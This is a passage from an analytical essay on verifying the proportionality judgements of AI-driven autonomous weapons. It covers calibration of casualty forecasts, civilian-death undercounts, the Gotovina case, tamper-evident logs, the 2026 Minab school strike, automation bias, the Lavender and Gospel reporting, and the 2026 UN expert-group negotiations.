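If the attacks are independent, their variances add up to 765, and the standard deviation of the total is √765, or about 28. If the forecasts were accurate, roughly 95% of such series would have between about 95 and 205 deaths. A total of 230 is nearly three standard deviations too high. That would happen by chance in only about one in 300 series, so it would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

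Reviewers should also look at how the deaths are distributed. If 50 attacks killed 3 people each and the other 50 killed nobody, the total would be exactly 150, but the forecast of a 70% chance of no deaths would be wrong.

Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the true mean is 1.8 instead of 1.5, the excess reaches two standard deviations only after about 340 attacks. Errors in the estimated risk of rare disasters are even harder to detect. If each of 100 attacks near chemical plants has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 1,500 people, the chance of no disaster is 90%. If the real risk is one in 100, that chance is still 37%, so a record with no disasters is only weak evidence about which risk is right.

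The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. When displaced families arrive in a town, they may fill every house near a launcher in the same week, and all the forecasts for that town will be too low. In an extreme case, the 100 attacks might fall into ten groups of ten, with every attack in a group causing the same number of deaths. The expected total is still 150, but the standard deviation rises to about 87, so a total of 230 deaths would not be unusual.

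### What accurate totals can hide

Suppose 100 launchers each stand beside a house. Half of the houses are empty, and an attack near any of the others would kill 3 people on average. Software that can't tell the houses apart might forecast 1.5 deaths for each attack. If the limit is 2 deaths per attack, the weapon would attack all 100 launchers and kill about 150 people, as forecast. Better software would forecast 3 deaths for each attack near an occupied house and none for the rest, so the weapon would attack only the 50 launchers beside empty houses and kill nobody. Reviewers therefore need to check whether more people die where the forecasts are higher, as well as whether the total matches the forecasts.

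The limit can also cause a problem that appears only in use, because it selects the cases in which the software has underestimated the harm. For example, the software might forecast 1.5 deaths for half of 200 occupied houses and 4.5 for the other half, when an attack would kill 3 people on average in either half. The forecasts are right on average, so testers who looked only at the average would find no bias. But if the weapon attacks only where the forecast is below 2, those 100 attacks kill about 300 people, twice the forecast.

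Reviewers learn nothing from casualty figures about the attacks that the weapon refused. They can learn something about military advantage by inspecting the wreckage, if they can reach it. Suppose a commander lowered the limit from 2 to 1.5, assuming that one launcher in four was useless. If inspectors find that half of the destroyed launchers had no working parts, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1 for future attacks.

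None of this tests the judgement of what is excessive. If one commander sets a limit of 2 and another sets 20, and their weapons use the same accurate forecasts, both weapons can pass every calibration check, even though the one with the higher limit may kill many more civilians.

### Counting the dead

Armed forces have often undercounted civilian deaths too badly for these comparisons to work. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq, interviewed witnesses, and compared their findings with the figures of the US-led coalition against Islamic State. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the rate of about one in 157 implied by the coalition's figures. They did not choose their sites at random from the whole campaign, so the ratio elsewhere may have been different, but the choice of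 sites alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The coalition later acknowledged more deaths, bringing its total to about 1,400. Airwars, which collects local reports, estimates at least 8,000. Some of the gap comes from different standards of proof, since Airwars can't confirm every report and the coalition counted only those it considered credible.

Khan's later investigation, *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), helps explain why the official figures were low. She obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties. Officials often dismissed reports because aerial video showed no dead civilians, even when the footage was short or the bodies could have been under rubble. For *In Search of Answers* (2020), the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute examined 228 US military investigations and found that investigators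 had visited the site in only about one in six.

An undercount can make inaccurate forecasts look accurate. Suppose a weapon's forecasts predict 150 deaths and 230 people die. If investigators find 65% of the dead, they will record about 150 deaths, and the forecasts will appear correct. Investigators may also miss the same people the weapon failed to detect. For example, the weapon's camera may show only dark windows before an attack, and a drone filming the ruins afterwards may show only rubble. If developers then retrain the software on the recorded deaths, it will keep underestimating how many people die.

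A force that can't visit every site could visit a random sample. Investigators who go only where somebody complained will miss families with no survivors and villages with no telephone connection. Random visits also show how often the video review misses a death, and the force can use that rate to correct its death counts for the sites it didn't visit.

Dorsey objects to reducing the judgement to numbers, but she wants armed forces to measure the same kinds of harm before and after an attack. Otherwise, reviewers may compare different things. For example, if an attack kills 2 people and injures 7, and the review records 9 casualties, a forecast of 1.5 deaths will seem far too low, although it was close. Reviewers can also undercount deaths if they include only people who died on the first day and leave out those who died of their wounds a month later. Dorsey also recommends using reports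 from affected communities and working with non-governmental organisations, which would help reviewers record harms, such as displacement, that aerial video can't show.

### The 200-metre standard in the Gotovina case

Without good records of an attack, investigators have to work backwards from the damage. The ICTY's trial of Ante Gotovina shows how this can go wrong. In August 1995 Croatian forces under his command shelled Knin and three other towns held by Serb forces. The trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military objectives or at the towns themselves. They assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military objective had been aimed at it, and they treated shells landing farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2011 they convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

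The appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not linked it to any evidence about the accuracy of the guns. They then acquitted the defendant by three votes to two. The majority thought the gunners might have fired some of the distant shells at moving troops or vehicles. The dissenting judges thought the rest of the evidence could still support the conviction.

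Suppose gunners fire 1,000 shells at lawful targets, and one in 20 lands more than 200 metres away because the guns are inaccurate. A court using the 200-metre standard would count those 50 shells as evidence of a crime, even though nobody committed one. If the guns were more accurate, 50 shells landing that far from their targets might be very suspicious.

The case was mainly about distinction, but the trial judges also found it disproportionate to shell places where Croatian forces believed the Serb leader Milan Martić was. The appeal judges objected that the trial judges had made no concrete comparison with the military advantage and no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. Even when investigators can measure damage to a building exactly, judging proportionality also requires weighing that damage against the military advantage.

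A reviewer who condemned every attack that killed more than 2 people would repeat the mistake of the 200-metre standard by treating chance variation as a fault. The calibration check avoids this by using the weapon's forecasts to calculate how much the results should vary. Even so, 230 deaths would show only that the forecasts were too low, not whether anybody knew this or had been careless.

### The record a reviewer needs

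Prosecutors in the Gotovina case spent years seeking Croatian artillery records that could have helped to show what the gunners were aiming at. For a learned system, the equivalent record would include:

- the images, reports and other inputs that the weapon received, with their times, and any messages that failed to reach it
- the exact version of the software and its settings
- the output, including the full forecast and any alternatives the software considered
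- the human instructions, such as the limit of 2, the operating limits, and who set them on what information.

The weapon should also record the attacks it rejects. Otherwise reviewers can't find out whether it rejects some attacks but carries out similar ones, or how many lawful attacks it rejects.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, proposes a shorter record for strikes that AI recommends. Units would note the model, its confidence score, the checks that people made and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would then combine the records. The author does not present this as Australian doctrine. The records would help reviewers notice when one model causes an unusual number of problems, but reviewers would also need the inputs and a working copy of the model to reconstruct a decision.

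An armed force could alter such a record after a disaster. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to detect this. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and they wanted to verify a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Their scheme works like this:

1. The state records the data just before and during each attack, including what the operator saw and the commands that the operator gave.
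2. A sealed device computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters even one bit of the original.
3. The device stores the hash with the time of the command.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes during regular visits, while the state keeps the records.
5. After a suspicious attack, the organisation asks for the record and checks whether it still matches the hash.

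Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection. A second box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired, so inspectors could check that a human command came first. Someone who stole the hashes would learn nothing useful about tactics.

The same method could protect the forecast, the limit and the software version in the launcher case, although Gubrud and Altmann did not design it to check proportionality. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, so it would have to transmit its record beforehand or carry a recorder that survives the explosion. If it keeps radio silence, inspectors may have nothing to examine.

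A hash also can't show that a record was complete or accurate when the device sealed it. If the weapon never logged a failed message from headquarters, the incomplete log would still match its hash. A state could refuse to hand over the record or claim to have lost it, though the hash would prove that a record had existed.

Even a complete record does not establish whether the limit was lawful. For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people with operational, legal or technical roles related to the Dutch military, and found that autonomous weapons could weaken accountability in reviews after use. Schipper also found that a framework for translating norms into behaviour that auditors can observe was of limited use for norms such as proportionality.

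### Replaying a decision

Reviewers who have the software and its recorded inputs can use replay, which means running the same version of the system on those inputs again to reproduce or vary a past decision. Learning that 9 people died can affect a human witness's account, but it doesn't change the software's output. Reviewers can also load last month's version of the software, whereas a witness can't decide the case again without the influence of any training he has had since.

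Here are some replays that a reviewer of the launcher case might run, with invented results for the last two:

| What the reviewer runs | Result | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The original software on the original inputs | 1.5 deaths, attack | The record is complete enough to reproduce the decision |
| The same software with headquarters' report added | 6 deaths, no attack | Delivering the report would have prevented the attack |
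| The previous version on the original inputs | 2.4 deaths, no attack | The latest update lowered the forecast |
| A corrected version on the last 500 attacks | 40 refusals | Investigators should look at these 40 attacks first |

Rerunning the system may not reproduce the original decision, because the record may lack an input or the software may include a random step whose starting value nobody saved. Reviewers can then run the system many times. If it approves the attack in 600 runs out of 1,000, the approval depended partly on chance, which a commander would have wanted to know before launch.

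Replay is less reliable when a different decision would have changed the later inputs. For example, a better version of the software might have flown the weapon closer to look through a window. The recording doesn't include that view, so reviewers can learn that the software would have taken a closer look, but not what it would have decided afterwards. Engineers can simulate the view, but the software's decision then depends on how many people they put in the room.

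### Duties to investigate

No general treaty rule requires a state to investigate every attack that kills civilians. States must investigate suspected war crimes, and Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders who learn of breaches by people under their control to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. These duties arise when there is reason to think someone did wrong. They may never arise if a weapon stays within its limit, its forecast looks reasonable and nobody knows that the house it struck was full of people.

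In 2006, the Israeli Supreme Court imposed a broader duty for the targeted killing of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Under the judgment, attackers need well-founded information about the target, must use a less harmful method such as arrest if they can, and must keep incidental harm proportionate. After each attack, the state must carry out a thorough and independent investigation of how precisely it identified the target and of the circumstances of the attack. In appropriate cases, it should compensate innocent civilians.

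This duty applies after any attack, even without prior suspicion. That would suit learned systems well, because reviewers who see only disasters can't calculate how often a forecast of 1.5 deaths is right. But full investigations take so much work that no state could carry out 1,000 of them. The commission on the Shehadeh strike reported more than eight years after the bomb fell. A more practical rule would require reviewers to compare the forecast with the best available casualty count after every attack, and to investigate fully both a random sample and the attacks with unexpectedly high harm.

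### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported, citing two of them, that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. One called the strike a "targeting error" and said US forces had mistaken the school for part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Intercept also reported that US forces had used outdated coordinates.

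The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017 and play markings on the ground in 2018. One US analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019, but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The planners lacked information that their own side held, as the weapon did in the launcher case.

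The evidence about AI's role is less clear. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, a targeting and command system made by Palantir. The school was entered into Maven with the wrong classification and later appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

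The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account, in which CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence and that the military ignored repeated warnings to check it again. Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different alerts. A log of what appeared on the planners' screens could show whether alerts were missing, which calls for better software, or ignored, which calls for changes in how people use it.

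In neither account does software decide whether civilian harm would be excessive. The Minab attack is therefore evidence about bad data and perhaps overreliance on software, but not about a machine's proportionality judgement. If the planners believed the building was military and expected no children inside, even a flawless comparison of harm and advantage would have been based on wrong facts.

The published legal criticism also concerns other rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report isn't binding, but it could support later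 court cases.

Even the number of dead is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, reports at least 165, and a letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) cites a reported 175, including 120 children. This is one of the most closely examined attacks of the war, and reviewers would probably have much less evidence after an attack that killed 3 people in a farmhouse.

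### Can later review replace testing?

An armed force still needs to test the software thoroughly before use, even if it carefully reviews its attacks. Reviews can improve the software, because war supplies the realistic cases that testers lack and reviewers can correct mistakes. However, these corrections don't help the civilians already killed. Compensation may help their relatives, but it doesn't undo a breach of the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

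A flaw repeats until somebody finds it. Suppose a weapon's forecasts average 1.5 deaths per attack, but its attacks kill an average of 2.3 people. If a force makes 20 attacks a day and needs 90 days to count the dead and recognise the problem, it will make 1,800 attacks and kill 1,440 more people than forecast in that time. Faster calculations wouldn't help much, because counting the dead takes most of the time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. At that rate, they would make 100 attacks in under two and a half hours, before anyone could search the rubble of the first.

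The best argument for later review is still that it allows faults to be corrected. A software update can reach every weapon at once, whereas retraining one commander doesn't change the others. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies, without waiting for an official finding. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But an update can introduce new faults, so it needs the same testing before use that later review was supposed to replace.

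The investigator usually belongs to the armed force that made the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper ordered the investigation of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which his own US Central Command had carried out. Officials said that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it at least until after the elections. A provision in a House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon says the investigation is not finished.

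Military investigators have an advantage because they can obtain secret records and question the people involved, but they also need staff. According to a letter from Rep. Crow's office, Central Command's team for preventing and responding to civilian harm has shrunk from more than 10 people to one. Sealed records and outside inspectors with security clearance could make military investigations more trustworthy, but only if the state lets the inspectors in.

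Criminal law is a poor remedy when a learned system makes the forecast, because a commander who honestly believed the forecast lacked the knowledge the war crime requires. Commanders can also be responsible for crimes they failed to prevent, but this normally requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one.

Once reviewers have reported that the weapon underestimates harm in towns full of displaced families, a commander who sends it to such a town can less easily claim not to have known about the fault. Convicting the commander could still be difficult, because knowing that the weapon's forecasts are often too low is different from knowing that a particular attack will cause clearly excessive harm.

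Reviews can deter negligence even without convictions. Officers who expect a review may read the reports more carefully, and an armed force can dismiss a negligent official without proving a war crime. But the deterrent is weak if most harmful attacks never reach an investigator. On Khan and Gopal's figures, the official count would have recorded civilian deaths for only about one in 31 of the coalition strikes that caused them.

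A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation for breaches. A state therefore can't escape responsibility by showing that its commander trusted the software and its developers knew nothing about the town. The claimant must still show that the attack broke the proportionality rule, which may require obtaining the weapon's records and determining whether the expected harm was excessive.

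Few victims get a chance to make that case. States rarely agree to let a court hear claims about what their forces did in war, and foreign courts usually grant them immunity. A state can also compensate victims without admitting a breach, as Germany did after the strike near Kunduz, so that nobody has to decide whether the attack was proportionate.

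## Keeping the judgement with a human commander

Testing and later review both verify the weapon's output. Several governments instead hold that the law requires people to make the proportionality judgement. On this view, the commander makes it before activating the weapon, and operating limits keep the weapon within the bounds of that judgement. A reviewer would then have to verify a human decision, which courts have long experience of doing.

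### Duties that fall on people

In the rolling text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate built on this idea at the group's last session, arguing that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and military advantage. She said that armed forces carry out those judgements through control measures, which they can apply to the weapon itself or to how and where they use it.

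In the launcher case, the commander judged that destroying a launcher in this area during the next two hours was worth up to 2 expected deaths. The measures of control were the limit of 2 expected deaths, the list of targets, the boundary of the area and the two-hour time limit. On the British view, a reviewer should ask whether a competent commander could have made that judgement, and whether the measures were good enough to carry it out.

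The ICRC's delegate similarly said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though it does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A commander who thought hard about the mission but had no means of limiting it would not meet this requirement.

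### Judging a set of attacks in advance

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon approves several possible attacks at once, without knowing which will happen. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes an "envelope" of time and space in which sensors, analysis and force operate without human engagement. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike inside this envelope, or when and where.

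The commander can still judge the attacks by kind. In practice this might go as follows:

1. Choose the target types, the area, the start and end times and the maximum number of attacks.
2. List the situations the weapon could meet within those limits, such as a launcher in a field, beside a farmhouse or in a school yard.
3. Use test results to predict what the weapon would do in each situation and how many civilians it would harm.
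4. Tighten the limits until every kind of attack they still allow is acceptable.
5. Decide how long the assumptions will hold, and who will watch for changes.

The fourth step requires more than an acceptable average. Suppose nine launchers stand in empty fields and a tenth stands beside a full house, where an attack would kill 6 people on average. The mean over all ten attacks is 0.6 deaths, well below the limit of 2, but the expected deaths from the attack beside the house are three times the limit. A commander who could have told the house from the fields by looking at a map can't rely on the average.

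Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. Treating the mission as a single attack, so that only its total harm and total advantage matter, would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of that rule, because it would pool the harm from strikes on ten separate launchers. The Protocol's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" doesn't settle whether ten strikes in two hours are one attack or ten.

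The duty to verify that a target is a military objective raises a similar difficulty when the commander names only a class of targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that an operator who selects the target beforehand can complete all four parts of that duty before deploying the weapon. It also cites an appeal judgment in which the court considered what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object attacked. A commander who has named only a class of targets does not yet have a specific object to form a belief about.

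The chair of the UN expert group made much the same distinction shortly before the group adopted its report. In another automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he distinguished between a particular formation that the attacking personnel have identified and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category still counts as autonomous. The loitering munition does this, because its commander authorised attacks on rocket launchers in general.

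### Limits that would have prevented the attack beside the house

The report about the displaced families reached headquarters but not the weapon. The commander could have set operating limits to guard against that kind of failure, though some limits would have worked much better than others. In this example, the weapon attacked 90 minutes after activation.

| Operating limit | Effect on the attack beside the house |
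|---|---|
| Attack only rocket launchers | None, because the target was a launcher |
| Make at most one attack | None on the first attack, but no repeats |
| Stop after one hour | Prevents it, because the launcher turned up later |
| Allow at most 1 expected death per attack | Prevents it, because the forecast was 1.5 |
| Make no attack within 200 metres of a building | Prevents it, whatever the forecast |

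The one-hour limit works here partly by luck. If the families had moved in before activation and the weapon had found the launcher after ten minutes, the limit would have made no difference. Lowering the casualty limit to 1 is also unreliable, because software that classifies a house as empty because its windows are dark could as easily have forecast 0.8 deaths as 1.5.

The 200-metre buffer is the best of the five because it doesn't depend on the learned forecast. It also doesn't make launchers near houses immune, since the armed force can attack them in other ways. If 8 of 20 launchers stand near buildings, an officer who spends 15 minutes studying each of those 8 needs two hours, instead of five for all 20. The weapon handles the 12 in open country. But the buffer depends on an accurate map, and displaced families may be sleeping in tents in a field where the map shows nothing.

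Limiting the number of attacks matters most when the same mistake would recur. If families have filled every house in the district, and each attack kills 6 people instead of the forecast 1.5, ten attacks kill 60. With a limit of two, the weapon kills 12 before it needs new permission. Norway's delegate defended limiting the number of attacks at the UN talks as a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. The limit only helps if whoever renews the permission has learned something about the first two attacks.

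According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the expert group had already concluded by 2023 that states should set similar limits on the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

### Whether the law requires a judgement for each attack

A commander who sets such limits has judged a class of attacks. The main legal disagreement about autonomous weapons is whether that is enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked states whether people could exercise judgement indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

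The chair had proposed that humans must "determine" that an attack will comply with the law, based on its anticipated effects. Israel's delegate objected that this could require a human determination for each use, which in Israel's view existing law does not. Israel wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than on how decisions are made. It said humans could exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.

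Singapore gave a practical reason for a similar position. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and no human could usefully intervene in that time.

The United States has long avoided the phrase "human control". Its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the phrase could cover both a pilot who releases a bomb and an officer who switches on a ship's automatic guns. According to Pakistan's delegate, the United States proposed at the 2026 talks that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. "Control" suggests that somebody can still steer or stop the weapon, whereas a judgement can be complete at the moment of activation.

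Norway accepted that judgement before activation is sometimes enough. But Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, and Norway argued that this can require a new assessment when circumstances change, and that people must then be able to apply the result to the weapon. Norway's delegate said that people need this ability only when the law requires a judgement, so they do not need constant direct control.

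Pakistan worried that a commander could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, regardless of what the weapon could actually do. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who read every available report before launching a weapon that nobody could recall would have shown care but lacked capacity.

Israel is right that the Protocol does not require a new human decision for every strike. Nobody judges each shell of an artillery barrage separately. However, an outcome-based reading suits distinction better than proportionality. Excessiveness depends on what people could have expected beforehand, so an attack can't be checked for proportionality unless somebody formed, or should have formed, an expectation about attacks of that kind.

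PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, bases its case for human control on the same difference between distinction and proportionality. It accepts that well-designed autonomous weapons could comply with the rule of distinction. But it holds that proportionality depends on values and on interpreting the particular situation, and so requires at least a minimum of human control. PACE's position leaves open whether a value judgement made at 14:00 about launchers in general still covers the launcher beside the house at 15:30.

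### Whether human approval is a real check

An armed force could avoid this dispute by having an officer approve every attack that the software recommends. The officer would then know the target, the place and the time. Approval protects civilians only if the officer notices bad recommendations.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary information, or to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it noticed about 97% of the same events. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when reliable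 instruments contradicted it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to targeting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to a system could make officers worse at checking it.

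Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did not find this bias in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Their Dutch participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than identical advice from a human expert. But people who defer equally to machines and experts may still be poor at checking either. None of these experiments tested officers judging proportionality, so they show a risk but not how large it is for that task.

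An armed force can't tell how well its officers catch unlawful attacks from how often they reject the software's recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 20 would cause excessive harm. A careful officer rejects 18 of the 20 and approves the other 982 attacks. A careless one rejects 2 and approves 998. Their approval rates, 98.2% and 99.8%, are similar, but the careless officer approves nine times as many unlawful attacks.

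Trainers could tell a careful officer from a careless one by planting clearly bad recommendations in an exercise. With 100 planted errors, the careful officer would catch about 90 and the careless one about 10. The result would overstate how careful officers are if they know the exercise contains traps, and it would cover only the clear cases on which experts agree. It would still be much better evidence of careful review than a signature on each attack.

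### The reporting on Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations that human approval failed in war concern the Israel Defense Forces. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male, even though a sample had shown that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

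Checking that a target is male catches an error only when the software has picked a woman, so it misses cases where the software has wrongly picked a male police officer or a man who shares a militant's name. If the account is accurate, automation bias is only part of the explanation, because the officers had too little time to find out whether the software was right.

Two other allegations concern proportionality rather than distinction. The sources said the army had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and over 100 for some senior commanders. They also described software that estimated how many people were in a house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house where ten had lived. The house might have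 been empty, or have held all ten and their displaced relatives.

The army denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. Analysts had to examine each target independently. The army also said that its procedures required an individual assessment of each strike's advantage and expected harm, and that it did not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive harm.

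The two accounts differ partly because one concerns the army's rules and the other concerns what officers did in practice. An army can require individual assessment while officers under pressure skip it, and a database can become a target list if people use it as one. Records of how long officers looked at each target, and how often they rejected one, could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

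Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, is less disputed. In November 2023 the army itself described it as a system for producing targets quickly, and said the goal was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's identification completely. Such a match could mean that the machine is excellent or that the person no longer checks. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had produced 100 in a day. Unless the number of officers rises as fast, each target gets much less attention.

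The reported casualty limits also expose a weakness in the case for human judgement. According to the sources, people rather than software decided that killing a junior militant was worth 15 or 20 civilian lives. Leaving the judgement with humans gives a reviewer somebody to question, but it doesn't ensure that the judgement is sound.

### From the December draft to the adopted report

States have not agreed on how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs, but they have agreed on a text. The December 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states "should" ensure through measures such as these:

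- a responsible chain of command, including a legal assessment by a human
- limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- safeguards to stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

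The draft also told states to prevent and mitigate automation bias as far as possible.

In the final week, Israel wanted the list of these measures to contain examples that states could use "where appropriate". It also wanted to allow a weapon to modify itself unless the change would violate the law. A proposal that week by the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, omitted the limit on the number of attacks, and the ICRC, Norway, Nigeria and others asked him to restore it.

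The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Officially, at least: delegates had stopped the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. In den Bosch summarised the result a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the group cut. Together they show these changes:

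| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law that human control must uphold | International law, in particular the law of armed conflict | International law applicable in armed conflict (chair); only the law of armed conflict (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Cut |
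| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References cut |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and effects | People must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |

Delegates argued at length over the new word order, "control and human judgement". Israel thought the old phrase could lead readers to assume continuous human control. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" directly before it would suggest that a machine could control itself.

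In den Bosch's summary mentions measures for exercising control and judgement without listing them. At least one provision on mission parameters seems to have survived, because Türkiye recorded its interpretation of it hours before the adoption. Türkiye reads the provision as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. It also stated that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A consensus that includes this reading doesn't oblige a state to have a human assess every attack.

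### The dispute over "explainable" and "traceable"

By July 2026 the draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, four words that were not in the December draft. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text has none of these requirements. For verification, these are the most important cuts. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

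States partly debated how much predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability to demand. Mexico and Peru supported explainability and traceability, and Ukraine called the requirement of predictability and reliability common sense. Australia, France and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

In the United Nations transcript of this debate, the British delegate questioned the wording, saying that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. She added that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to "track and reconstruct the lifecycle, data lineage, and decision logic" behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Because this meaning overlaps with explainability, she suggested keeping only "explainable", though the United Kingdom did not object to the concept of tracing.

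Her definition combines tasks of very different difficulty. An armed force can keep records of its software versions and training data if it makes the effort. Reconstructing the decision logic is harder because learned systems are opaque, and record-keeping alone doesn't change that. A state could sincerely promise to keep the records and still be unable to reconstruct the decision logic.

On the second-to-last day, the chair's draft still included the disputed terms. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair conceded that some delegations did not regard them as agreed legal terms, but he kept them, with clarifications, because many others valued them. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

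Removing the words does not make opaque weapons lawful, because a commander who can't anticipate a weapon's effects can't judge whether they would be excessive. But an explicit requirement would have given military lawyers something to demand from a manufacturer before the purchase.

### The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes going beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, so their status can change. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon.

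This would help a judgement made in advance stay valid for longer, because the commander would not have to predict whether a target would still be military. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained the restriction and cites the December 2025 text, but that version uses the vaguer phrase "military objects". The July draft dropped it.

The restriction wouldn't have saved the people in the house, because a rocket launcher is a military objective by nature. The restriction protects civilians from a weapon that misidentifies them or their property as a target, but does much less for civilians who happen to be near a real one. The ICRC also wants limits on area, duration and scale, which are the limits that bear on proportionality.

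### The two-year mandate of November 2026

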